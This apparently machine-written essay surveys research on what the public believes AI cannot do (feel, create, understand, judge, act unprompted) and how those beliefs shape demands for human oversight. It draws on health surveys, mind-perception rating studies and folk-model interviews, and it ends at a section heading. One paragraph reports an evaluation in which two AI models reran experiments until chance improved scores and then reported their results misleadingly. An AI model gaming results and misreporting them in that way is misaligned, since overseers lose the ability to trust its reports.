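# What the public believes AI cannot do, and how those beliefs shape demands for oversight

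## What people mean when they say AI cannot do something

A folk model is an informal, often unstated account of how something works, which people use to predict it and decide how to treat it. People have folk models of illness, money and the weather, and many now have one of artificial intelligence (AI). It usually includes some limit beliefs, which are beliefs that AI cannot do or have some particular thing, such as feel pain or write an original poem. Psychologists and pollsters study these beliefs partly because they may lead to oversight demands, the things people ask for to keep AI in check. Some people want a human to make the decision, or at least a human they can reach. Others want safety standards, liability, a slowdown or a ban.

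People ordinarily explain one another's behavior by wishes and beliefs, and a tool's behavior by what somebody built it to do. These older explanations fit AI badly. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (an AI system that developers train to continue text, and usually train further to hold conversations and carry out tasks) is manufactured, but it also replies to its users. People use both kinds of explanation for it, not always consistently.

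Many people would want a doctor to check a diagnosis produced by AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Most were open to AI doing various jobs in a clinic, but only with human oversight. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes a Gallup poll that similarly found that patients are more open to AI making decisions about their care than their providers assume, but that this openness depends on human oversight.

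The reasons behind the request vary. For *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026) conducted 36 interviews with kidney transplant patients, 21 of which included a spouse or other support person. The patients' German treatment center was testing a model that estimates the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. There was hardly any disagreement about who should have the last word. Thirty trusted their doctor more, six gave a mixed answer and nobody trusted the AI more. The missing "human touch" worried 29, and 28 worried about less personal treatment. Some feared that the AI would make mistakes or miss something about their case that a doctor would know. A 57-year-old man dreaded a future in which "the doctor no longer thinks" and people simply carry out the computer's instructions.

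Thirty-six interviews at one center cannot show how common each worry is among patients in general. The answers also may not reflect settled views on the limits of AI, since 31 of the 36 people interviewed said they did not know how such systems work. Those who pictured a predictive model thought of data processing in the background, while those who pictured something they would talk to worried more about authority and communication.

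### Cannot now, never could, should not

People who say "AI cannot diagnose me" might mean that present systems are not good enough, that no machine could ever do what a doctor does, or that a machine should not do it, however good it gets. "Cannot" can express all three meanings, and speakers rarely say which they intend.

A participant in *Community perspectives on health AI*, a study based on group deliberations, wanted a human there to catch little mistakes because AI is "not a hundred percent there yet". A 64-year-old woman surveyed in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* likewise wanted pathologists to work alongside AI "in the early days of use". These are claims about current AI, so researchers can test them, for example by giving an AI and pathologists the same slides and counting the errors, though the results may not hold for next year's system.

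An emergency medicine resident told the interviewers in *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* that "a robot can never show empathy just like humans". No failure by a present system can prove that "never", though a single success could refute it if people agreed on what counts as success. They may not agree, because "show" is ambiguous. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, includes a study in which patients rated a chatbot's answers slightly above those of specialists for empathy. If showing empathy means producing words that patients find empathetic, that result counts against the resident's claim. If it means being moved by the patient's trouble, the ratings are irrelevant, and the claim has to be judged by arguments about what empathy is and whether a machine could have it. Sassi and colleagues face the same difficulty. Most of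 their participants considered empathy uniquely human, and the researchers leave open whether AI lacks it permanently or because of how developers currently design these systems.

Other people mean that AI should not do something. Another participant in the *Community perspectives on health AI* deliberations thought that the patient, or whoever represents the patient, should be "always making the final decision". Even a perfect record would not refute that view, because it is about who has the right to decide. That is a moral and political question, involving matters such as consent, dignity and who answers for a mistake. Facts can still matter indirectly. For example, someone who opposes AI diagnosis because doctors would lose their skills is making a prediction that researchers can check.

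Researchers make a related distinction between performance-based objections, which would fade if the AI did the job well enough, and principle-based objections, which would remain however well it did. "Cannot now" is an objection about performance, and "should not" is one about principle. "Never could" is also about performance, so in theory good performance would overcome it, but people who believe it expect the AI never to perform that well and may be as firm in a survey as people with a moral objection. People with any of these three beliefs would choose the same survey option asking for human review, and the difference between them would show only if the AI improved and they noticed.

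### What the beliefs are about

The most common beliefs about AI's limits are that it cannot feel, create, understand, make moral judgments or act unprompted. Psychologists who study mind perception, the judgment that something has mental capacities, mostly use two broader categories of perceived capacity: experience, the capacity to feel, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. Nearly all of these beliefs have an outward version about what a system does, which tests can settle, and an inward version about what, if anything, goes on inside it.

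Of the five, feeling has the most to do with inner experience. Someone who believes that an AI cannot feel sorrow can still accept that it can write that it is sorry. In medicine, the belief that AI cannot feel usually appears as a worry about empathy, and the ambiguity in the resident's remark recurs throughout the interviews.

People who say AI cannot write an original poem may mean that it cannot write one that is new and that readers think is good. Or they may mean that an original poem has to come from something the poet lived through, in which case their belief about creating is really a belief about feeling. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is creative may come from people using these different meanings.

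The claim that AI lacks understanding is more useful in practice, because people use it to predict failures. A patient quoted in *Perceptions and insights*, an assessment of AI-assisted psychiatric triage, thought the system was acceptable but could miss the "gut" feeling and anybody who did not fit the usual pattern. This can be tested, since it implies that the system should do worse on unusual cases. But a person can also believe that a system that passes every such test still understands nothing, and no test result could settle that claim.

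People who say AI cannot judge right from wrong may doubt that thoughtful people would accept its verdicts, but they often have responsibility in mind as well. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, clinicians held that the final interpretation and the responsibility lie with the clinician. Even if an AI matched their judgment in every case, a court might still be unable to hold it to account.

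The old view of the computer as a tool most influences beliefs about whether AI can act unprompted. On this view, a program only does what somebody programmed it to do. This is partly true, since computers do execute instructions, but it is a poor guide to systems built by machine learning, because their developers do not write the rules that produce each answer. Those rules come from training on large amounts of data, and even the developers may be unable to predict the result.

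### Two routes from belief to demand

A patient who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis may think the AI lacks care, context, or accuracy that a human has to supply. *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of earlier studies, reports similar concerns. Patients doubted that a machine could offer the experience and professional standing that made them trust their doctors, and they pointed to its inability to recognize emotions. The review also cites a Dutch study in which 78% of women did not fully support AI reading screening mammograms without a radiologist.

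Or she may think the AI is too capable. She may expect it to be good enough, or at least persuasive enough, that doctors defer to it and nobody is really in charge, so somebody must restrain it. Respondents to the pathology survey often raised the loss of human control over decisions. One Parkinson's patient thought many people would find it "very scary" to learn that a machine makes the decisions about their health. Such remarks are hard to classify. People may fear a machine because it is powerful or because it does the job badly, and the speaker may not have decided which.

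The two routes lead to different predictions. Convincing people that AI is more able should weaken the demand for oversight among those who think it too limited, and strengthen it among those who think it too capable. A survey that records only how many people want human review cannot tell these routes apart. Where both are at work in one population, they may partly cancel, so a flat average can hide large shifts in opinion. Experiments that change what people believe about an AI, and then measure what rules they want, are better at separating them. The type of oversight people want also helps. Having a nurse sit with the patient makes up for something AI lacks, while a ban on autonomous systems restrains its power. Human review does both, so a demand for it doesn't show which belief is behind it.

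Some demands for oversight may take neither route. A patient may want someone she can complain to or sue without having any view about what AI can do.

Whether a belief about AI is true, whether it influences what people demand, and whether the demand is sensible are separate questions. A patient may ask for a doctor because she wrongly believes that an AI cannot read a scan, yet a doctor's check may still be sensible for reasons of accountability she had not considered. Conversely, a true belief about a limit can lead someone to request a human reviewer who has no time to do the review.

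### ELIZA and the AI effect

Neither route requires people to judge AI's abilities correctly, and two old observations suggest that they often will not. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist of the school that mostly repeats patients' own words back to them, largely by turning statements into questions. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Users nevertheless began to credit the program with understanding and motives, in some cases even though they knew it was simple. Weizenbaum later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

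"Delusional" may be too strong a word. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noted that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse ELIZA, which looks more like keeping up a game than making a mistake. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought the famous story about his secretary's attachment to the program missed the point, which was that the secretary needed a place to put her feelings. The way people treat a machine is therefore uncertain evidence of what they believe about it, and this has complicated research on the subject ever since. Weizenbaum's own conclusion was about what machines should not do. He held that people should keep certain kinds of thinking for themselves, a position that the AI pioneer John McCarthy called "moralistic and incoherent".

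Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, remarked in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine solves a problem, people stop counting the problem as evidence of intelligence. Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it had won by brute force, without real understanding. This shift in what counts as intelligence is called the AI effect, though some researchers use the term for a shift in what people consider essential to being human. Some philosophers defend the shift, with some reason, against the complaint that it moves the goalposts. Deep Blue may have shown that a machine can play superb chess without much of what we value in thought. If so, chess was a bad test of intelligence, and people were right to drop it.

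ELIZA's users credited the program with a great deal on thin evidence, whereas Deep Blue's critics conceded rather little even when the evidence was strong. If people commonly respond as Deep Blue's critics did, and discount each new ability once AI has it, then the "too limited" route could persist through almost any advance in AI.

### The beliefs as of December 2026

AI has now done some of the things people commonly said it could not do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was long perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification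 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the argument. Breitner, who created one of those checkers, calls the proof "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). In September, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had fully formalized its results in Lean. The belief that a machine could never produce deep new mathematics was wrong, at least as a claim about what machines can output.

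AI's record in research more broadly is patchier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the testers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both reported their results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also failed to match it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average on everyday work at Epoch,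 such as graphic design and planning research projects.

These findings describe what AI cannot do now, and they may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a November report in which the evaluator METR estimates that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also estimates that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

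AI systems can act unprompted to some extent. In some research projects they now propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published on November 30 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. "It only does what somebody programmed it to do" is no longer a useful description of such systems, even though they still depend on people.

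Whether any AI feels anything is unsettled. Proofs and failed experiments are evidence about what AI systems can do, but researchers have no agreed test for whether these systems experience anything.

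## Rating studies: which mental capacities people grant to AI

Rating studies usually name a being and a mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and ask people how much of that capacity the being has. The ratings are evidence of what people believe about machines, but researchers cannot yet test whether a machine feels pain. Ratings can show which capacities people most firmly deny to AI, and which of these denials tend to occur together. If people who think AI cannot feel also tend to think it cannot tell right from wrong, the two beliefs may have a common source, and people who give up one might hold the other less strongly.

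### Agency and experience

Most of this research relies on a one-page paper, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). In it, Gray, Gray and Wegner examined whether people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more, or on several. They collected 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people. The surveys covered 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot designed for social interaction.

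Each survey on mental capacities covered only one of 18 capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain. Respondents saw two characters at a time and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of it. The 13 characters made 78 pairs, so each respondent to the pain survey answered 78 questions about pain.

The researchers calculated an average score from these answers for each character on each capacity, which gave them a table of 13 rows and 18 columns. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding columns that rise and fall together. If the characters that score high on pain also score high on fear, the two columns carry much the same information, and a single new score can replace both. Factor analysis produces the few new scores, called factors, that best reproduce the whole table. It also gives each capacity a "loading" on each factor, which is roughly how closely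 the capacity follows that factor. The researchers name each factor based on what the capacities with the highest loadings seem to have in common.

Two factors explained almost all the variation in this table. Each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variation to such an analysis. The first factor accounted for 15.85 units, or 88%, and the second for 1.46, or 8%. By a common rule of thumb, researchers keep a factor only if it explains more than one unit, the amount a single capacity contributes, so the second factor narrowly qualified. Gray and colleagues named the first factor experience. Eleven capacities were mainly associated with it: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They named the second factor agency, and the other seven capacities were mainly associated with it: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition,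 planning, communication and thought.

The 88% means that most of the differences among these particular characters lie along one factor, and a different set of characters could have given a different split. It does not mean that feeling makes up most of what people understand by a mind. The second factor is needed to describe characters that are high on one factor and low on the other. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe the robot as low in experience and moderate in agency, and the dog as high in experience and low in agency.

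Respondents to some of the surveys gave personal judgments instead. One question was which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) and weakly with experience (r = 0.22). Another question was which character it would be more painful to harm, if the respondent had to harm one. Those answers correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) and weakly with agency (r = 0.26). These results suggest that people would be more ready to blame a robot than to mind hurting it. But the correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of which was a machine, so they are only a rough guide to how people treat AI.

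### Body, heart and mind

Each respondent in that study judged the characters on only one capacity, such as pain or joy, so no one had to think about how two capacities relate. The strong link between pain and joy means only that the people who judged pain and the people who judged joy put the characters in much the same order. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that this captures how people sort beings, but not necessarily how they divide up mental life.

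So they reversed the task and had each person rate one being on 40 capacities. In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. They chose these two because people disagree about them. Everybody grants a human adult nearly every capacity, so ratings of one would show little. A second study repeated the first with 406 new people. In the third, 200 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from an adult human to a stapler.

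Three groups of capacities emerged every time. The body group included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. The group the researchers called the heart included embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint. The mind group included remembering, recognizing someone, seeing, communicating and making choices. These groups divide the capacities differently from the older ones. Gray and colleagues had put pride under experience and morality under agency, whereas here both were in the heart group and pain was in the body group.

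The same opinions can produce both patterns, as in this invented example. Suppose people rate four beings from 0 to 10 on three capacities. The upper half of the table gives each being's average ratings, and the lower half gives the four individual answers behind the robot's averages.

| | Feels pain | Feels pride | Tells right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (average) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog (average) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
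| God (average) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Woman (average) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Robot, rated by Ana | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot, rated by Ben | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot, rated by Cara | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Robot, rated by Dev | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A researcher who compares the beings finds that ratings for pain and pride rise together, from the robot and God up to the dog and the woman, while ratings for telling right from wrong follow a different pattern. Pain and pride therefore seem to belong to one dimension (experience) and morality to another (agency). A researcher who looks only at how the four people rate the robot gets a different grouping. Cara and Dev grant it some pride and some moral sense, and Ana and Ben grant it less of both, but whether a person grants the robot pain doesn't predict whether she grants it pride. Here pride and morality appear to belong together, with pain separate. Both researchers can be right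 because the first is studying where people place a robot among other beings, while the second is studying which beliefs about a robot tend to occur together.

That is more or less what happened with the real data. When Weisman and colleagues used the older method of comparing characters, they got agency and experience again, both with the original 18 capacities and with their own 40, so the method made the difference. But judging by a single odd item, their own studies were not as pure as the lower half of my table suggests.

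"Doing computations" had a strong negative loading on the body group (−0.73 in the first study), so people who said an entity could feel hunger tended to say it could not do computations. This is probably because half of the participants rated a beetle and the other half rated a robot, so the body group may partly reflect the difference between living and manufactured things. In the fourth study, which used 21 entities, the loading shrank to −0.40, and the three groups remained.

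The number of factors also depends on which capacities researchers include and how they decide how many factors to keep. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) pointed out that several of the original 18 capacities, including consciousness and pride, had loaded almost equally on both factors. Malle wrote longer lists and used a stricter rule, which keeps only factors larger than those that chance produces in repeatedly shuffled data. With 54 capacities, the older rule of thumb suggested five factors and the stricter one suggested three. Malle's three were affect, moral and mental regulation, and "reality interaction", which covers perceiving, learning and communicating. Under some conditions, the first two each split in two, making five.

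Sorting mental capacities into three groups is probably better than sorting them into two for studying what people believe AI cannot do. In the older two-group scheme, agency includes both memory, which nearly everyone grants a computer, and morality, which many people don't. An AI could therefore get a middling agency score from someone who rates it middling on everything, or from someone who thinks it has perfect memory and no moral sense. Those two people might want different kinds of oversight.

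### What people grant to language models

Participants in those studies did not rate language models. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 US adults to rate how capable current models were of 40 things, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Most of the items came from the list that Weisman and colleagues had used, but the researchers dropped some, including pain and guilt. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12. Participants almost unanimously denied that the models had physiological capacities, and they denied emotional ones nearly as firmly.

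Everyone in this study rated the same kind of thing, so the groups of capacities reflect only disagreements between people, as in the lower half of the invented table. The cognitive group included reasoning, knowing things and having intelligence. The emotional group included having thoughts, intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness. This split is surprising because, in everyday speech, it is hard to see how something could reason without having thoughts. Perhaps people take "reasoning" to describe what a model produces and "having thoughts" to describe something going on inside it. If so, the belief that AI cannot act on its own may be closer to the belief that it cannot feel than to any view about its competence.

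The study also included an experiment in which some participants first watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the rest watched nothing. The companion video compared talking to a model to talking to a close friend who truly cares. People who saw it rated emotional capacities at 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 for everyone else, and cognitive capacities at 5.00, compared with 4.47. The effect held when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video. Physiological ratings did not change. A short message can therefore shift these beliefs, but even people who saw the companion video rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

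*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found a similar gap for ChatGPT. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults rated how capable it was of each of 20 mental states, from 1 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The ten states related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear, averaged 12.

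People about to meet an AI companion also rated AI higher on agency than on experience. Banks and Li recruited 46 people at fairs, shopping venues, campus centers and a museum, and had each of them chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jackie on the app Replika. Before the chat, participants rated AI in general on items from Gray and colleagues, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agency averaged 4.24 and experience 2.31. After the chat, they rated Jackie at 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience, so they considered it about as capable of feeling as they had considered AI in general. The sample is too small for precise averages, and only two participants regularly used an AI companion, so the study is weak evidence about committed users.

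People who doubt that current AI has a mental capacity may still expect future AI to have it. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked both groups how likely AI systems were to have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that AI systems already had it, 30% that they would by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. These estimates were fairly close, but the groups differed more on whether AI would never have subjective experience, to which the median member of the public gave a 25% chance and the median researcher 10%.

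In the previous section's terms, most people's doubts about AI feeling are nearer to "cannot now" than to "never could". The dates deserve less weight than the general direction, though, because some respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90% and could not answer "never". Both groups' median year for a 50% chance was 2050, so Dreksler and colleagues warn that this date may be too early.

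The same survey asked whether an AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience. Most of the public thought it would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task for which most AI researchers thought so. People who believe that AI has no experiences and that writing complex books requires them would face a conflict if an AI wrote one they admired. They could conclude that the AI has experiences, decide that writing such books never required them (an instance of the AI effect), or deny that the book is any good.

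### How far the wording moves the figures

Headlines about these studies can give a very different impression. The University of Waterloo's 2024 press release *Is AI conscious?* gave the answer "Most people say yes", and Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* made much the same claim. Both were about a survey that Colombatto and Fleming ran in July 2023, in which people rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly not having conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly having them). A third chose 1, and "most people" referred to the other two thirds, who gave any rating from 2 to 100.

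Three other surveys show how much people's answers depend on the question. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on national US samples from 2021 and 2023, who read a definition of sentience and then answered yes, no or not sure. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) updates that series. The polling company Verasight asked 1,000 Americans a much broader question for *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026).

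| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, May 2026 | Do non-human entities, such as animals, nature or robots, experience feelings? | 68% agree |
| Colombatto and colleagues, summer 2024 | Does ChatGPT have conscious experiences, from 1 to 100? | 57% above 1; median 6 |
| Sentience Institute, 2026 | Are any current AIs sentient? | 17% yes |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Is ChatGPT sentient? | 10% yes |

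The Verasight figure is almost useless as evidence about AI, because anyone who thinks dogs have feelings could agree. The question in the second row is reasonable, but every answer except 1 counts as a "yes" toward the 57%, and people who aren't sure still have to pick a number. When Anthis and colleagues offered "not sure" as an answer to whether any current robots or AIs were sentient, about four in ten people chose it.

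In the survey behind that 57%, half of all respondents, including those who chose 1, answered 6 or lower out of 100. The mean was about 22, though hardly any respondents gave an answer close to that. Dreksler and colleagues found the same skew, with a public median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Most people put the chance that present AI has experiences near zero, but a minority find it quite plausible and raise the average.

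Answers also depend on whether the question names a system. In 2023, 20% of people thought that some existing robot or AI was sentient, twice as many as thought so of ChatGPT. They may have had another machine in mind, possibly a secret or fictional-sounding one. People associate "AI" with different technologies, so two people who disagree about whether AI can feel may be rating different things. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 29% of US adults named chatbots as the first technology they associated with AI, while 8% named robots and science fiction and 7% named images and videos.

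The studies differ in their samples as well as their questions. Gray and colleagues used volunteers who found a website, and Malle's first study used undergraduates. Chen and colleagues recruited people with no programming experience and little knowledge of AI, but more than nine in ten had at least a bachelor's degree. The surveys by Anthis and colleagues and by Sentience Institute are better for estimating what Americans as a whole believe, because their samples are matched to the census.

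Comparisons over time are most reliable when the question stays the same, and answers to repeated questions have changed little. Sentience Institute found that 18% of Americans thought some current AI was sentient in 2021, before ChatGPT, and 17% did in 2026. The belief that AI has emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to its 2021 level. The share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest rating on the consciousness scale rose from 33% to 43% between the summers of 2023 and 2024, though Colombatto and colleagues suspect this reflects a difference between the samples.

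Even ratings of cognitive ability have not always risen as the technology improved. Chen and colleagues repeated ten of their items with 604 new people in August 2025, and the average rating fell from 5.58 to 5.22 for the cognitive items but stayed about the same for the emotional ones. Models had become considerably more capable in the nine months between the two studies. The researchers suggest that ratings may have dropped because people had become more familiar with the technology. The drop may also have come from a change in screening, since the first study screened people by how much they knew about AI and the second by how often they used language models. Both studies predate the AI proofs of late 2026, so they cannot show how people respond to those.

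### Ratings and behavior

A rating of "can feel" may not express a belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes an expression, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from the thought that seems to lie behind it, and notes that people with different attitudes may use the same expression. It also distinguishes direct attributions from indirect ones, such as "it cares", which imply consciousness without mentioning it. A survey respondent who gives an AI 3 out of 7 for happiness might mean that it is a little happy, that it probably isn't happy but nobody knows, or that it writes cheerful sentences. The scales do not distinguish these meanings. Asking for a probability, as Dreksler and colleagues did, rules out the first reading, and supplying a definition makes the third less likely.

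People's behavior toward machines is also inconclusive evidence of what they believe about them. Some of ELIZA's users confided in it even though they knew it was a simple program, and the pattern seems to be general. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents while acknowledging that the agents had none. Banks and Li describe earlier research in which indirect signs of mind perception, such as how people predict a robot's behavior, differed from what the same people said when asked directly. Some researchers conclude that people hold two beliefs, one of them unspoken. A simpler explanation is that thinking "it wants to turn left" helps people predict what a machine will do, and they can think this way without believing that the machine wants anything, much as they say that a car refuses to start.

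Two of the studies above measured ratings and behavior in the same people. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and counted how often they changed their answers to match it. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often, and if anything took it slightly less. People who rated it as more intelligent did take its advice more often. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the companion video again raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities, but viewers agreed with a model's answers to factual questions about as often as other participants did, roughly three times in four.

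Both tasks were about facts, where it hardly matters whether the adviser has feelings. Believing that an AI has feelings made no difference in a quiz about populations, but it might well affect whether someone confides in a chatbot or deletes it. The results do show that ratings of mind are not a general measure of how much people will rely on AI, since a person can grant an AI more feeling without deferring to it more, and can follow its advice while giving it the lowest possible score for happiness.

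## Interviews and knowledge surveys: how people think AI works

Ratings show which capacities people think AI lacks, but seldom why they think so. Someone might think an AI cannot write an original poem because it copies poems from a database, or because it has never been in love. To learn the reason, researchers ask people how they think the system works. The answers are relevant to oversight because people tend to look for faults where their beliefs about how it works lead them to expect faults.

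### Drawing out a folk model

This kind of research began with social media feeds. Facebook chooses which posts each user sees with an algorithm that users cannot inspect, so they have to guess how it works. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the algorithm had done. They found ten "folk theories" (this literature's term for folk models), and users made plans based on theirs. In *"Algorithms ruin everything"* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz instead analyzed 102,827 tweets from a backlash against rumors that Twitter would let an algorithm order its timeline. They found that people with more detailed theories reacted in more specific ways.

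Researchers who study chatbots have kept the approach and added ways to get people talking. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three factual questions, and interviewers also asked them, "How do you think ChatGPT generates responses?" Other researchers have people draw what happens between question and answer. Focus groups produce more explanations because people react to one another, but a confident speaker can sway the rest. Diaries let people record odd incidents while they are fresh, though keeping one may make people think about the system more than usual.

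The wording of a question can also influence what people report. In 2018, Shank and Gott asked people to describe a real encounter with a machine, using one of four prompts (*People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). One prompt was to describe a time when the machine seemed to express its own desires or beliefs, and people did so. But on a scale from 1 to 5, participants in that survey gave the machine in their story an average of only about 2.3 for having desires and the same for having beliefs. A story about a machine that "wanted" something is therefore weak evidence that the person telling it thinks machines want things.

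Many people may not form a mental model of how AI works until someone asks them. Nearly all the kidney patients and companions Sassi and colleagues interviewed said they did not know how AI systems work, but then described them.

### What people answer

The clearest figures come from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Mishra (2026) reanalyzed the data in *How do people think AI works?* Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. The pollsters also asked what the AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt.

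| Answer offered | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Mishra counts the second answer as correct. The four shares add up to 100%, so people who didn't know apparently had to pick an answer, and blind guessing would give each one about 25%. Many of the 28% who answered correctly may have guessed. Guessing alone wouldn't explain the 45% who chose the database answer, so the database model seems to be common.

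When the poll asked how AI learns to write, 39% said it read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 51% knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can do this. That may be too harsh, because the question also tests vocabulary, and someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact may never have heard the term.

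Interviews help explain the reasoning behind such answers. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, some of whom drew how they thought it worked. Some saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher", with separate parts that interpret the question, gather material and write the reply. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that generates the reply word by word.

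In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about manipulation. In each of 11 scenarios, participants compared two replies to the same message, one of them manipulative. In one scenario, the user announces that he has stopped taking his medication. One reply praises his courage, and the other urges him to talk to a doctor. Some participants explained the manipulative replies as the system trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was merely predicting text. Still others said that it had no inner states but described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues do not report how many participants gave each explanation.

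Samples this small can show that a folk model exists and how the people who hold it reason. They are also fairly likely to reveal common models. If one person in ten held a model, a random sample of 19 would miss it only about 14% of the time (0.9^19). But small samples are weak evidence of how common a model is. Six people out of 19 is 32%. Even if the 19 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 55%, so the 32% does not confirm the poll's 28%. Neither the 19 nor the young, mostly well-educated participants in the manipulation study were a random sample.

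Experts have folk models too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) points out that "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker. Lin draws six misconceptions from scientific, public and institutional writing: that language models are just autocomplete; that they produce the average of the internet; that they only repeat memorized text; that they remember everything a user tells them, or nothing; that training them to behave well merely adds a removable filter; and that they think like humans, or understand nothing. According to Lin, each generalizes something true of one part of the system to the whole.

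Lin's paper is an argument and contains no new data on how many people hold these beliefs. The list also omits the script model, which a fifth of Americans chose. Lin may have left it out because people who write about language models know that nobody writes the answers in advance.

These studies did not ask which rules people with each model would want. The expectations and demands described below are mostly inferences about someone who holds a model consistently, and real people are often less consistent.

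### "It looks the answer up"

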